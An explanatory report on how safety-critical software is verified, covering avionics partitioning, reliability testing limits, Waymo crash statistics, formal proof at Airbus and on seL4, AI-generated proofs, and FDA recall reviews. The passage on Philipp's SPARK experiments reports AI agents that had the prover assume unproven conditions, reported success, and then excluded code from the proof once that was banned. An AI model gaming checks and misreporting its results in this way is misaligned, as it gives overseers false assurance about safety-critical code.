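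Avionics makers long kept programs apart by giving each its own hardware unit. Kesseler wrote in 2004 that a unit usually ran just one application. Newer aircraft run several applications on a shared computer and separate them by partitioning. The main standard for this is ARINC 653. The operating system gives each partition its own area of memory and fixed slots of processor time. If a maintenance program crashes or gets stuck in a loop, it shouldn't be able to overwrite the autopilot's data or take its processor time.

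Every partition then relies on the operating system, so it has to meet the requirements for the highest criticality level it hosts. But it can be small, and many products can share the cost of certifying it.

### When separation fails

Partitions can still affect each other through hardware they share. Feiler, Hansson and colleagues describe how an application can run more slowly than expected when other devices move data directly in and out of memory and compete for the same connection. The application's data stays intact, but its answer may arrive too late. In later slides, Feiler warns that partitioning doesn't guarantee isolation if the partitions share undocumented resources.

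Partitioning doesn't stop bad data from travelling along a permitted route either. Feiler gives the example of a navigation unit that supplies airspeed to the flight management system, which sends commands to the autopilot. The original safety analysis assumed the unit would fail by sending nothing, and the design handled that. But vibration could make two circuit boards touch, so the unit kept sending corrupted values. The flight management system would then make the wrong correction and stall the aircraft, even if every component stayed inside its partition.

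Separation can also introduce delays, because a partition has to wait for its next time slot before it reads new data. Feiler, Wrage and Hansson modeled an aircraft in which a command passing through the flight guidance system had to reach the control surfaces within 25 milliseconds. The first analysis gave 46 milliseconds, mostly because of these waits. The engineers could have run the partitions twice as often, doubling the demand on the processors, but in this exercise they chose to renegotiate the requirement. After suppliers added details of their own software, the calculated delay grew to at least 185 milliseconds, including 100 from one slow task.

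Cars have had problems with separation too. In Barr's Camry tests, the safety features could fail to respond when a single task stopped. A safety feature needs to be independent of the component whose failure it guards against, or the same fault can disable both.

### Reuse, restricted languages and slow change

Reuse lets companies pay for some of the evidence only once. Kesseler describes vendors who sell an operating system kernel with all the documents needed to certify it, so the buyer has to certify only the new application. But DO-178B made no allowance for products certified under other industries' safety standards. The related standard for ground-based air traffic systems was more flexible. At one of its middle levels, a commercial product could qualify with a year of failure-free use, though at the top level no amount of service experience could replace the required process.

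Reuse also saves less when the old code needs changes. Hilderman claims that rewriting a component is quicker and less risky unless at least 80% of it can stay the same, and that most software falls below 50%. He expects most modules written under DO-178C to reach at least 70%, the same proportion that the $9.2 billion estimate assumes for a whole aircraft. If less code is reused, that estimate is too low.

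Restricted languages such as SPARK also make each line easier to check, and MISRA C does the same for C, the language most common in cars. Many of these rules discourage or ban functions that call themselves, because they make it hard to calculate how much memory a program could need. Barr's team ran into this problem with Toyota's stack. The restrictions make coding somewhat less convenient for programmers, but they can reduce the work for everyone who checks the code later.

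Avionics makers also save money by changing certified software as little as they can. Feiler notes that the cost of recertification isn't proportional to the size of the change. For example, replacing 128-bit encryption with 256-bit encryption may be a tiny edit, but the stronger encryption needs more processor time, which can delay other tasks and create a new hazard. Engineers then have to repeat the timing and safety analyses for code they didn't change.

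New technology has a similar fixed cost. Kesseler says that under DO-178B, the first company to propose a new technique had to do all the work of convincing the authority that it was acceptable. Later applicants could point to the precedent, so each company had a reason to let a competitor go first. This caution limits how much unfamiliar software regulators have to assess, but it also delays improvements, including ones that would make aircraft safer.

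### The comparison with chip design

Chip designers also face growing complexity, and they have better records of how they deal with it. In long-running industry surveys, they report how much of their effort goes into verification and whether the first chips they manufactured worked. First-pass success is a useful measure because a mistake forces the company to correct the design, pay for another production run and wait for new chips. The survey answers are still self-reported, though, and a chip that works the first time may contain unnoticed defects.

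Safety-critical software has no comparable public series. Programmers can rebuild a program in minutes, so there is no obvious first attempt to record. A regulator could instead track how many hours each project spends on verification at each criticality level, and how many problems its reviewers find in software that the developer considered finished. The data would have to separate new code from reused code, or a company could seem to be getting more efficient just by changing less code.

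Tools may also have helped hardware engineers more than software developers. IDA, where Tate works, found that over thirty years software developers' hourly productivity had improved much less than hardware designers'. That comparison covers weapon systems in general, so it can't show how well chip verification has kept up. Over the same period, engineers moved more and more functions from hardware into software.

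## What testing cannot show

The level A target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that at this rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But nobody can confirm the target by running the software and waiting for it to fail, because that would take hundreds of thousands of years. The test would take as long for a program of a hundred lines as for one of ten million.

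### Three divided by the rate

Suppose a program fails at random, at a constant average rate of r per hour. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−rt). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below r, the test has to be so long that a program failing at rate r would get through it only 5% of the time:

e^(−rt) = 0.05, so t = ln 20 / r ≈ 3 / r

Reaching 99% confidence takes 4.6/r hours of testing without a failure. If the program fails once during the test, reaching 95% confidence takes 4.7/r hours instead of 3/r. The table applies the rule to the failure rates for avionics levels A to C.

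| Level | Target rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time on one machine | Time on 1,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |
| B | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| C | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |

For software that acts only when called on, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown, the rule gives a number of demands instead of hours. Similarly, showing that an AI model misbehaves in fewer than one in a million conversations would take about three million representative conversations without a failure.

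### Debugging and extra versions

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined two apparent ways around this limit. One is a reliability-growth model, in which testers record how the failure rate drops each time they fix a bug, then extend the trend to predict the final program's reliability.

The two NASA researchers tried this on data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. They assumed a flight-control system that handles ten inputs a second and may have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. That allows fewer than three failures per quadrillion inputs. On the fitted trend, the program would reach that rate after 23 fixes. But each bug is rarer than the last, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000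 years of testing. For the other five programs in the experiment, finding the last bug that must be fixed to meet the requirement would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Even these figures hold only if every fix works. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, warns that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it could make the program. His conservative solution is to treat the program as new after each fix and count only the failure-free time since then. He also cites data on nine IBM products in which about a third of the faults would each show up only once in 5,000 years of running, so fixing one of them hardly improves reliability.

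The other idea is to have three teams write the program separately, run all three versions, and take the majority answer. If each version gives a wrong answer once in a million runs and their errors are independent, two will be wrong on the same run about three times in a trillion. A system that runs once a second would then have about a 1 in 100 million chance of failing in an hour. To get this figure, testers would need to measure only the failure rate of each version, which is feasible.

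The calculation holds only if the versions of a program fail independently. Butler and Finelli show that without this assumption, the chance of failure in an hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because programmers make similar mistakes and some inputs are hard for everyone.

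More reliable versions might come closer to failing independently, but testers couldn't confirm it. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. Joint failures would then be about a thousand times as frequent as independence implies, yet testers would probably not see one in 100 years of testing. Using several versions can still make a system safer, but nobody can tell how much safer.

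### Starting from a belief

Engineers usually have some reason to trust a program before they test it, but the 3/r rule does not account for this. Littlewood and Strigini therefore used Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it as evidence comes in.

They began with an observer who considers all failure rates equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, this observer's probability that the program will survive another t hours is:

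t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for some time without failing has an even chance of running that long again. After 1,000 hours without a failure, it has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000, but only about a 0.1% chance of lasting another million.

An observer who starts out more confident can reach a stronger conclusion, but mostly because of that initial confidence. In one example, an observer watches a program run for 1,000 hours and then gives it an even chance of lasting a million hours. The observer must have put that chance at 46% before the test began, so the test added only four percentage points.

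### What other evidence adds

Avionics certification relies on the development process because the committee behind DO-178B found no sufficiently trustworthy way to estimate the probability of errors in finished software. A good process justifies some confidence before testing, but it's hard to say how much. If ten projects have used a method and all have met their reliability target, an observer with no other information should give the next an 11/12 (92%) chance of success. That is well short of near-certainty, and few methods have even ten measured successes. Littlewood accepts that airliners' safety records have since vindicated the engineers who approved them, but adds that equally competent engineers got it wrong with the Ariane 5 rocket.

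Designers can also avoid needing such reliable software. British nuclear guidelines told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. The Sizewell B power station has a primary protection system with about 100,000 lines of code, and a much simpler hard-wired system as a backup. To show with 99% confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 demands, it must handle 46,000 test demands without a failure, and engineers ran a test of that size on the primary system. Because the test demands weren't statistically representative of real ones, experts accepted a claim of only 1 failure in 1,000 demands, which turned out to be enough for the plant.

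Littlewood suggests a way to estimate the reliability of a complex primary system with a simple backup. Suppose the primary fails on 1 in 10,000 demands, and there is a 1 in 100 chance that the backup contains any fault. If these are independent, the chance that both systems fail on a demand is at most one in a million. Confirming that figure by testing the whole system would take about three million demands. The argument still assumes independence, but this assumption is more plausible than assuming that two complex programs fail independently.

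Conservative Bayesian methods combine this kind of prior confidence with test results. An assessor states only a limited belief, for example 90% confidence that the design meets its target, and the calculation assumes the worst case consistent with that belief. This makes the assumptions visible so that other people can challenge them, but the method still needs them. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Strigini (2025) says that confidence after a period of safe operation still depends heavily on the confidence held beforehand.

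Service history provides far more hours than any test. If 10,000 airliners each fly 3,000 hours a year, they accumulate 30 million hours annually. One year without a failure would show a failure rate below 1 in 10 million hours, but reaching 3 billion hours would take a century. This evidence also comes only after passengers have taken the risk, so regulators can't use it to decide whether to approve a new type of aircraft.

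Hours of past operation count as evidence for a new use only under strict conditions. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) requires that the software receive the same mix of inputs as before, that someone noticed every past failure, and that no hidden factor affected the results. Ladkin describes a developer who assured assessors that a program didn't depend on GPS at all. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. A long record from places with good GPS reception would not have revealed the problem.

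For some small programs, testers can avoid statistics by trying every input. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, calculated that a 32-core computer could do this within 24 hours for software that takes three 8-bit integers and three yes-or-no flags. Those inputs have 134 million combinations, which would take under four hours to test at his rate of 320 tests per second per core. A fourth 8-bit integer would raise this to 39 days. Testing every combination of just two 32-bit numbers would take 57 million years.

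Exhaustive testing can show that a program meets its specification on every input, which sampling cannot do. It needs an automatic way to tell right answers from wrong ones, and it can't detect a mistake in the requirements. It is also much harder if the program remembers earlier inputs, because testers then have to try sequences of inputs.

### Driverless miles

Driverless cars illustrate these limits well, because human drivers crash often enough to provide a benchmark. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, used the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/r rule, a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

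This is the minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. The table also gives their figures for fleets that do have deaths and injuries.

| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
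| A rate 20% below human drivers' (with an 80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 161 million |

Prior confidence can raise or lower the number of miles required. The conservative Bayesian method in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) reduces the 275 million miles to 69 million, but in a scenario with 43 deaths it requires 10 to 20 times as many miles as alternative methods.

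Derek Jones, replying to Strigini on the mailing list, called the RAND calculation silly because it assumes only 100 cars. He calculated that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day could cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini answered that RAND was asking how to justify putting so many cars on the road in the first place.

By June 2026, cars from Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, which is about the minimum in RAND's calculation. Waymo calculates that they were in 82% fewer crashes involving an injury than human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same areas. That is about 183 crashes instead of 1,024. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the reduction was 95%, or about 3 crashes instead of 58.

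Chance can't plausibly explain differences this large. The human benchmark is less certain, because Waymo assumes that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the insurance industry's safety institute (IIHS), reports a similar result, with 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles. This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have been in fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the city streets where they operate, but it doesn't cover freeways or snow.

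The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Waymo says that it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison, and it doesn't report deaths separately. Its total is slightly below the threshold of 275 million miles, which applies only if there have been no deaths. Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 Incident Tracker*, an anonymous and not very reliable source, lists a fatal collision involving a driverless car in January 2025. Waymo's comparisons include crashes regardless of fault, so a death caused by another driver would count.

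With one death, the threshold rises to about 435 million miles. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over Waymo's distance, and a fleet exactly as dangerous would have a 20% chance of having one or none. The national rate includes rural roads and freeways, so the right benchmark for city streets could be quite different. The large drop in serious injuries makes it likely that deaths have fallen too, but a car could avoid most ordinary crashes and still have a rare fault that kills people.

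Software updates make the count harder to interpret. Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions because splitting them up would leave too little data for each. This is reasonable for measuring how the service has affected safety so far, but it can hide a bad release. If one version were ten times as dangerous as the rest but drove 1% of the miles, it would raise total crashes by just 9%.

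Under Littlewood's strict rule, every update resets the count to zero. In its June report, Waymo (2026) gave a total of just over 220 million miles through March, so its fleet was adding about 50 million miles a quarter. At that pace, with the whole fleet on one version:

- A week of driving would probably be enough to show that an update still causes fewer injury crashes than human drivers, who would have about 15 over that distance.
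- For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, it would take nearly four weeks without a single one.
- For deaths alone, the fleet would have to drive for about 16 months without a death or a software change.

Resetting the count completely after a small update is probably too harsh, since most of the car's behaviour stays the same. But ignoring updates is too generous, because many medical device recalls came from changes made after release. Crash totals can also miss a specific hazard, such as the risk of driving into closed construction zones, which led to a recall of nearly 4,000 Waymo cars in June 2026 (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

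Waymo approves new software by checking each candidate version against its own safety criteria before release, rather than by relying on its crash record. It uses crash data afterwards to see whether that process works. A good record is a reason to trust the process, but the first passengers to ride with a new version depend on checks Waymo made before that version had driven a mile on public roads without a driver.

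## Automated analysis and machine-checked proof

Testers can't try every input to most programs, but a tool can sometimes establish facts that hold for every input by analysing the code instead of running it. Static analysers do this automatically for common mistakes such as dividing by zero. Formal proof can also show that a program gives the right answers, but people must first define those answers and usually have to help with the proof.

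### Static analysis

Suppose a sensor gives whole-number readings from 0 to 255, and a program uses them like this:

```
gap = reading - 100;
if (gap < 10) gap = 10;
result = 5000 / gap;
```

An analyser can track the range of values each variable could have. After the first line, `gap` lies between −100 and 155. The second line raises anything below 10 to 10, so the range becomes 10 to 155. Zero is outside that range, so the division can't fail. Without the second line, the range would include zero, and the tool would warn about the division. The warning would be correct, because a reading of 100 would crash the program.

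Computer scientists call this abstract interpretation, because the tool works with an approximation of the program's values. Unlike the pattern-searching tools that NASA used on Toyota's code, such an analyser can't miss an error of the type it covers. But it can report errors that could never happen. Suppose the program had no second line and divided by `gap * gap + 1`, which is always safe because a square is never negative. A simple analyser would treat the two factors as separate numbers between −100 and 155, calculate that their product could be anything from −15,500 to 24,025, and raise a false alarm.

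Developers reduce false alarms by tailoring the tool to one family of programs. Souyris, Wiels and colleagues report in *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* that the analyser Astrée handled 500,000 lines of Airbus code with almost no false alarms, and fast enough for a normal project. Its developers had specialised it for control programs generated automatically from diagrams, so the result may not hold for handwritten code. At Adelard, by contrast, analysts had to review 2,462 reports to find eight issues.

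Airbus also uses analysers that calculate the longest time a task could take and the most stack memory it could need. A reliable upper bound on stack use could have settled whether the stack in Toyota's engine software was 41% or 94% full.

A clean result from Astrée means the program is free of the errors the tool covers, such as division by zero and reading past the end of an array. It doesn't mean the program calculates the right thing. If the programmer had typed 500 instead of 5000 in the example above, the result would still have been clean.

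### Formal proof

To prove that an answer is right, engineers need a specification to compare it with. They usually write a contract for each function, which states what must be true before the function runs and what it then guarantees. Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues (2018), in *Formalise to automate*, give an example from Airbus, a function that checks whether a data transfer has finished. In simplified form:

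```
status = read_register();
code = OK;
if (busy(status)) code = BUSY;
else if (error(status)) code = ERROR;
return code;
```

The contract requires the function to return BUSY if the transfer is still running, ERROR if it has ended with an error, and OK otherwise. The proof tool works backwards from the last line to find what must be true earlier. If the busy signal is on, the third line sets the code to BUSY. If only the error signal is on, the fourth line sets it to ERROR. If both are off, the code is still OK from the second line. No other case is possible, so the contract holds for every value the register could contain. In this example, the tool completed the proof without human help.

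Airbus's contract also requires the function to read the register exactly once, presumably because the hardware could change it between two reads. Reading a changing clock in two steps caused the timer defect that Stroud described. A proof tool can check a read-once requirement as easily as the others.

Loops are harder to verify because the tool may be unable to determine how many times they will run. An engineer has to supply an invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and remains true after each pass. If the invariant is too weak, the proof fails even when the code is correct.

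### Proof in place of tests at Airbus

Airbus began moving these tools from research into its software teams in 2001. *Formal Verification Workbench for Airbus Avionics Software* (Duprat, Favre-Felix and Souyris, 2006) describes how proof replaced unit testing, in which engineers test each function separately, for a critical application on the A380. Airbus later did the same for parts of the software on the A400M and A350. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) reports that proof took less effort overall than unit testing, even including the extra work of checking the compiler's output. The paper attributes this mainly to easier maintenance but doesn't give the size of the reduction.

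Dassault experimented with proof on the flight-control software of its Falcon business jets, in units of about 50,000 lines. Engineers wanted to show that a few hundred assumptions would hold even if the software received abnormal inputs. A static analyser proved about 85% of them, and theorem provers handled the rest. Dassault had previously justified these assumptions by hand, so it had no testing costs to compare with.

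DO-333, a supplement to the avionics software standard DO-178C, lets developers replace some tests with proofs. Test-coverage measures such as MC/DC don't apply to a proof, so developers must instead show that their requirements define an output for every input and that the code has no unintended links between inputs and outputs. Moy and Ledinot acknowledge that formal methods can't detect every missing requirement.

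Airbus's unit proofs can also miss mistakes in how one function uses another. When one function calls another, the tool replaces the called function with a simple stand-in, so the proof can pass even if the programmer has misunderstood what that function does. Souyris and colleagues were developing a method to prove groups of functions together, but until that works, engineers have to find these mistakes by testing the assembled program.

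In 2018 Airbus still considered completely formal development impractical for most avionics software. Brahmi and colleagues estimated that verification made up about 70% of the software's development cost, and that this share was steadily growing. They attributed this to software growing exponentially while most verification methods changed slowly. This is one of the few direct statements from a manufacturer that checking has become harder relative to building. Airbus aimed to cut the cost of design and unit verification by 75% by writing designs in formal languages from which tools could generate proofs or tests. For one component, tools produced 78% of the design, code and verification data, though this doesn't mean they saved 78% of the work.

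Few companies have adopted formal verification of software as extensively as Airbus. A study for Germany's cybersecurity research agency, Cyberagentur (2026), found that the practice has never come into broad industrial use.

### seL4

The best-documented proof of a real program is of seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and passes messages between programs. It can provide the separation that partitioning depends on.

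The seL4 kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code when its first proof was finished in 2009, according to *Proof Statistics* by Trustworthy Systems, the research group that developed seL4. The proof ran to 200,000 lines and covered 7,500 of the lines of C, leaving out the code that starts the kernel.

The team described the kernel at three levels of detail. An abstract specification defines what each operation should do, a more detailed specification defines how, and the C code implements it. The team proved that the detailed specification allows only behavior that the abstract one allows, and that the C code never departs from the detailed specification. Isabelle, a program for writing and checking proofs, checked every step.

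As a result, important properties the team proves about the short abstract specification also hold for the C code. The team later proved, in about seven person-months, that programs can't change data without permission. It estimated that proving this directly for the code would have taken ten times as long.

*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein and colleagues, 2014) reports that the team spent 2.2 person-years building the kernel and 20.5 proving it correct. Nine of the 20.5 went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse, and 11 into the proofs. The team estimated that building a similar new kernel and proving it correct would take eight person-years in total.

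That comes to $362 per line for the original work, or $127 for a repeat. The team compared this with the cost of certification under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for computer product security. An industry rule of thumb is that certification at the scheme's second-highest level costs $1,000 per line, which would be $8.7 million for seL4. Even the top level doesn't require a proof that covers the code, so the team concluded that its method cost less and gave more assurance. But this compares one research project's costs with a rule of thumb, and nobody has certified the same kernel both ways. Klein, Andronick and colleagues also estimate in *Provably Trustworthy Systems* that the proved kernel cost about five times as much as ordinary good-quality embedded software.

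Assuming 225 working days a year, the seL4 team completed about 1.7 lines of C per person per day. The rate for a second kernel would be 4.8, which is within the range of 3 to 12 in Rockwell Collins's figures for level A avionics software. A second kernel might therefore take about as much effort per line as conventional level A code, not counting any work needed for aviation certification.

Engineers found 16 bugs in the C code through early testing and student projects, and another 144 during the proof, or about 17 per thousand lines. The early testing was much lighter than level A requires, so these figures can't show how many bugs a proof would find in fully tested avionics.

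The proof also assumes that the handwritten assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware work correctly, according to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. The proofs don't rule out information leaks through timing. They also don't apply if a cosmic ray changes the memory, so a proof of this kind would not have covered the corrupted data behind the Airbus A320 order.

Still, the kernel has stood up well to attack. In a US military research programme that used an autonomous Boeing helicopter, a team of hackers received full control of a Linux system running on seL4. They couldn't break out of it to affect the rest of the system, although they had successfully attacked earlier versions of the programme's vehicles.

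Any change to the code can require changes to the proof. In one case, a change to less than 5% of the seL4 kernel forced the team to rework 17% of the proof. Small optimisations that took a day to program took two or three days to verify. By the time *Provably Trustworthy Systems* was published, the proofs had grown to more than 600,000 lines, while the kernel still had only about 10,000 lines of C.

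### Does the work grow with the square of the size?

The team expects a repeat of the proof to take six person-years for 8,700 lines of code. Scaling up from that estimate, a million lines would take about 690 person-years if the work grew in proportion to code size, or about 79,000 if it grew with the square of the size.

In *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015) examined 15,018 lemmas, the intermediate statements that make up a larger proof, from seL4 and two other software projects. They found that the length of a statement's proof grew with the square of the number of definitions the statement relies on. A statement that relies on 200 definitions would therefore need a proof about four times as long as one that relies on 100.

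When a proof covers a whole system, the number of cases to consider can grow faster than the system itself. To prove that a kernel never leaves its memory in an inconsistent state, engineers have to consider every relevant piece of data and every operation that could change it. If the number of pieces of data and the number of operations both double, the number of combinations quadruples.

But a bigger program doesn't necessarily need bigger lemmas. If it needs twice as many lemmas of the same size, the proof only doubles in length. Klein and colleagues combined the result with two other findings from seL4, that specifications grow in proportion to code and that effort grows in proportion to proof length. Together, these suggest that effort grows with the square of specification size, but the three studies measured different things, and the team says a reliable forecast needs more work.

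The relationship for single lemmas is much weaker unless researchers leave out definitions that the proof never uses, which they can identify for certain only after finishing the proof. The multiplier also differs between projects, so results from one can't directly predict the effort another will need. When other researchers tested about 200 entries in a public archive of Isabelle proofs, a quadratic relationship fitted only about 50 of them well, though the best fits were mostly proofs about software.

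Comparing whole systems doesn't settle how fast proof size grows with specification size. microkerneldude's *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), a post on the blog of Gernot Heiser, whose group developed seL4, gives sizes for six verified systems. It also corrects the usual figure for seL4's proof, because only 165,000 lines of the original were handwritten. seL4 has 2.9 times as much specification as SeKVM and 6.9 times as much proof, which implies that proof size grows as specification size to the power of 1.8. But seL4 has 3.5 times as much specification as CertiKOS and only 1.7 times as much proof, which implies an exponent of 0.4.

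Modular design can also reduce the work. If effort grows with the square, splitting a system into ten equal and independent modules cuts it to a tenth, since each module takes a hundredth of the original effort. In real systems, engineers also have to specify and prove the connections between modules, so the saving will be smaller. Heiser doubts that modular design would help much with seL4, where almost everything depends on everything else.

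### Proofs written by AI

Proof suits AI well because a checker rejects any invalid step. The model then has to try again, but its mistake doesn't end up in the finished proof. When an AI reviews code, its mistakes can end up in the finished review.

*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a small language model trained to suggest the next step in seL4's proofs. Isabelle tried each suggestion, and other tools discarded those that did not advance the proof. The system proved 77.6% of the theorems in its test sets, compared with 40% for Isabelle's best built-in automation and under 10% for earlier methods that used language models.

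Most of the theorems it proved had short proofs, so they accounted for only 36.2% of the lines of proof. It succeeded on about 20% of theorems whose human proofs ran to more than ten lines. If every line takes equal effort, automating 36.2% of them would make proof-writing about 1.6 times as fast. People had already stated the theorems, so the experiment didn't test whether AI could decide what to prove.

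Larger models have gone much further. *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming* describes two projects in F*, a language from Microsoft Research for writing programs together with their proofs. In one, AI agents wrote a verified garbage collector (code that frees memory a program no longer needs) for the programming language OCaml. In the other, they wrote a verified version of TLS 1.3, the protocol that secures most web traffic. Each came to more than 100,000 lines of code and proof, and both worked with existing software. The F* developers warn that agents can produce far more than people can review.

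Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* reports an even larger saving on a narrower task. AI translated all 1,276 statements in a textbook on program proofs from the proof language Rocq into another, Lean, and proved that the translations matched the originals. It handled 97% of them without help. People spent about 15 hours on the six hardest, and AI then finished the rest. Theorem Labs estimates that the whole job would have taken people 2.75 years and claims a 350-fold speed-up on the verification. The 15 hours apparently don't include building the system that generated the specifications.

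*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) gives the most useful cost figures for new code. Philipp, who works at the German security company secunet, had AI agents write encryption and communication software in SPARK. A proof tool then checked 49,280 proof obligations, which are conditions such as an array index staying within bounds. About 5,000 came from a component written by people.

For one encryption method, FrodoKEM, a junior developer had needed about six weeks to write and prove a comparable program. Supervising the AI took about six hours, a fortieth of the time. Philipp lowers the saving to 20-fold to account for reviewing the code and preparing the agents' instructions, and calls the comparison "illustrative only". For most components, including FrodoKEM, the proofs showed only that the program had no run-time errors, which is similar to what Astrée shows and much less than the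 seL4 team proved.

### What the prover missed

Philipp's software still contained defects after every proof had passed. The AI had written a step that was correct only for the smallest of FrodoKEM's several sizes. The proofs passed because the step never caused a run-time error. Tests against published answers for the smallest size also passed, and only the tests for larger sizes revealed the mistake.

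Another defect was in an implementation of SSH, a protocol for secure remote connections. The AI had swapped two inputs when calculating the encryption keys, and the specification didn't give their order. The program still completed its initial exchange with another computer, because that exchange didn't use the keys. The first encrypted message then failed in a test against OpenSSH, a widely used independent program.

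Encryption software can also leak secrets through the time it takes to run. Proofs of correct output can't detect this, so Philipp added separate timing tests.

The agents sometimes weakened the check instead of fixing the code. When an agent couldn't prove some conditions, it had the tool assume they were true and reported success. After a human reviewer noticed, Philipp forbade this, but the agent then excluded parts of the code from the proof. Banning such exclusions completely wasn't practical because some code legitimately needs them.

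### What cheaper proofs would buy

Philipp's figures allow a rough estimate of how much growth AI could offset. If proof effort grows with the square of the specification's size, a 20-fold cut in the cost of proof would let the same budget cover a specification 4.5 times as large (√20). A 40-fold cut would cover one 6.3 times as large (√40). If specifications double in size every four years, these savings would offset about 9 to 11 years of growth.

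| How effort grows | Size of specification for the same effort | Years of growth offset |
|---|---|---|
| With the square of the specification | 4.5 to 6.3 times | 9 to 11 |
| In proportion to the specification | 20 to 40 times | 17 to 21 |

This calculation is only an illustration, because it combines a saving on simple proofs in SPARK with a growth rate for much harder proofs in Isabelle. It also assumes that AI doesn't speed up the writing of new code. If specifications doubled in size every year instead, the square rule implies that growth would cancel the saving in two to three years. For proof to keep up indefinitely with specifications that double every four years, the effort needed for a given amount of proof would have to halve every two years. AI has recently improved fast enough to make that plausible, but the effort needed to check specifications may fall more slowly.

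### Whether specifications become the limit

Even a simple specification is easy to get wrong. Heiser gives the example of a function that sorts a list of numbers. If the specification requires only a list of the same length in increasing order, a function could ignore the numbers it is given, return 0, 1, 2 and so on, and still pass. Requiring every number in the output to come from the input rules that out, but the function could still turn 1, 0, 1 into 0, 0, 1. The specification also has to require each number to appear as often in the output as in the input.

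A specification can also contradict itself, and then a tool can prove anything. *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (Tomb and Joshi, 2025) gives the example of a search function specified to return a whole number strictly between two limits. With limits of 0 and 1 no such number exists, so the verifier accepts a proof that a list containing only 42 and 43 also contains 45. Tomb and Joshi, who work at Amazon, built a tool that detects such empty proofs and finds code that could change without breaking the proof. The tool can reveal gaps in a specification, but not a requirement that nobody thought of or implemented.

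Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects AI to reduce the work of proof so much that specification becomes the main challenge, but argues that this is still progress because specifications are much easier to write than proofs. Specifications can still be long, however, and seL4's has about 4,900 lines for 8,500 lines of C. At that ratio, a million lines of code would need about 576,000 lines of specification. If people could inspect specifications as fast as code, inspecting these would take about 34,000 reviewer-hours at Fagan's speeds, compared with 58,700 for the code itself.

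People may not have to read all of a specification closely. The seL4 team gained confidence in its specification by proving shorter, more general properties, such as that programs can't change data without permission. For tasks like translation, the original program can serve as the specification, as in lf-lean, although its mistakes will carry over. Philipp suggests that standards bodies publish specifications that proof tools can read, which would have caught the errors in FrodoKEM and SSH.

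These methods work best where someone has already decided what the software should do. A new aircraft function has no earlier program or published standard to check it against, and a neural network may have no precise specification. AI could help by drafting requirements and looking for cases they don't cover, but engineers still have to decide what is safe.

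## Whether regulators' staff keep up

Even when a company checks its own product thoroughly, a regulator has to decide whether to believe the results and whether to step in if something goes wrong later. Few published figures show whether regulators' staff can keep up with this work. Medical device recalls are a partial exception, because the GAO has measured more than once how long the FDA takes to close them.

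The FDA aims to close a recall within three months of the manufacturer finishing it. GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025) found that the FDA missed this goal for 74% of the closed recalls that had begun in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. GAO had earlier put the figure at 51% for recalls that began between 2005 and 2009.

### What it takes to close a recall

The manufacturer nearly always starts the recall. It notifies hospitals and other customers, repairs or collects the devices, and sends the FDA progress reports. For some recalls, FDA staff or contractors also contact customers to find out whether they received the notice and followed it. When the manufacturer thinks it has finished, it asks the FDA to close the recall. FDA staff then review the progress reports, the results of any customer checks, and the records of what happened to the devices. For class I recalls, where the device could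 well kill or seriously injure someone, the FDA's device specialists must also agree to close it.

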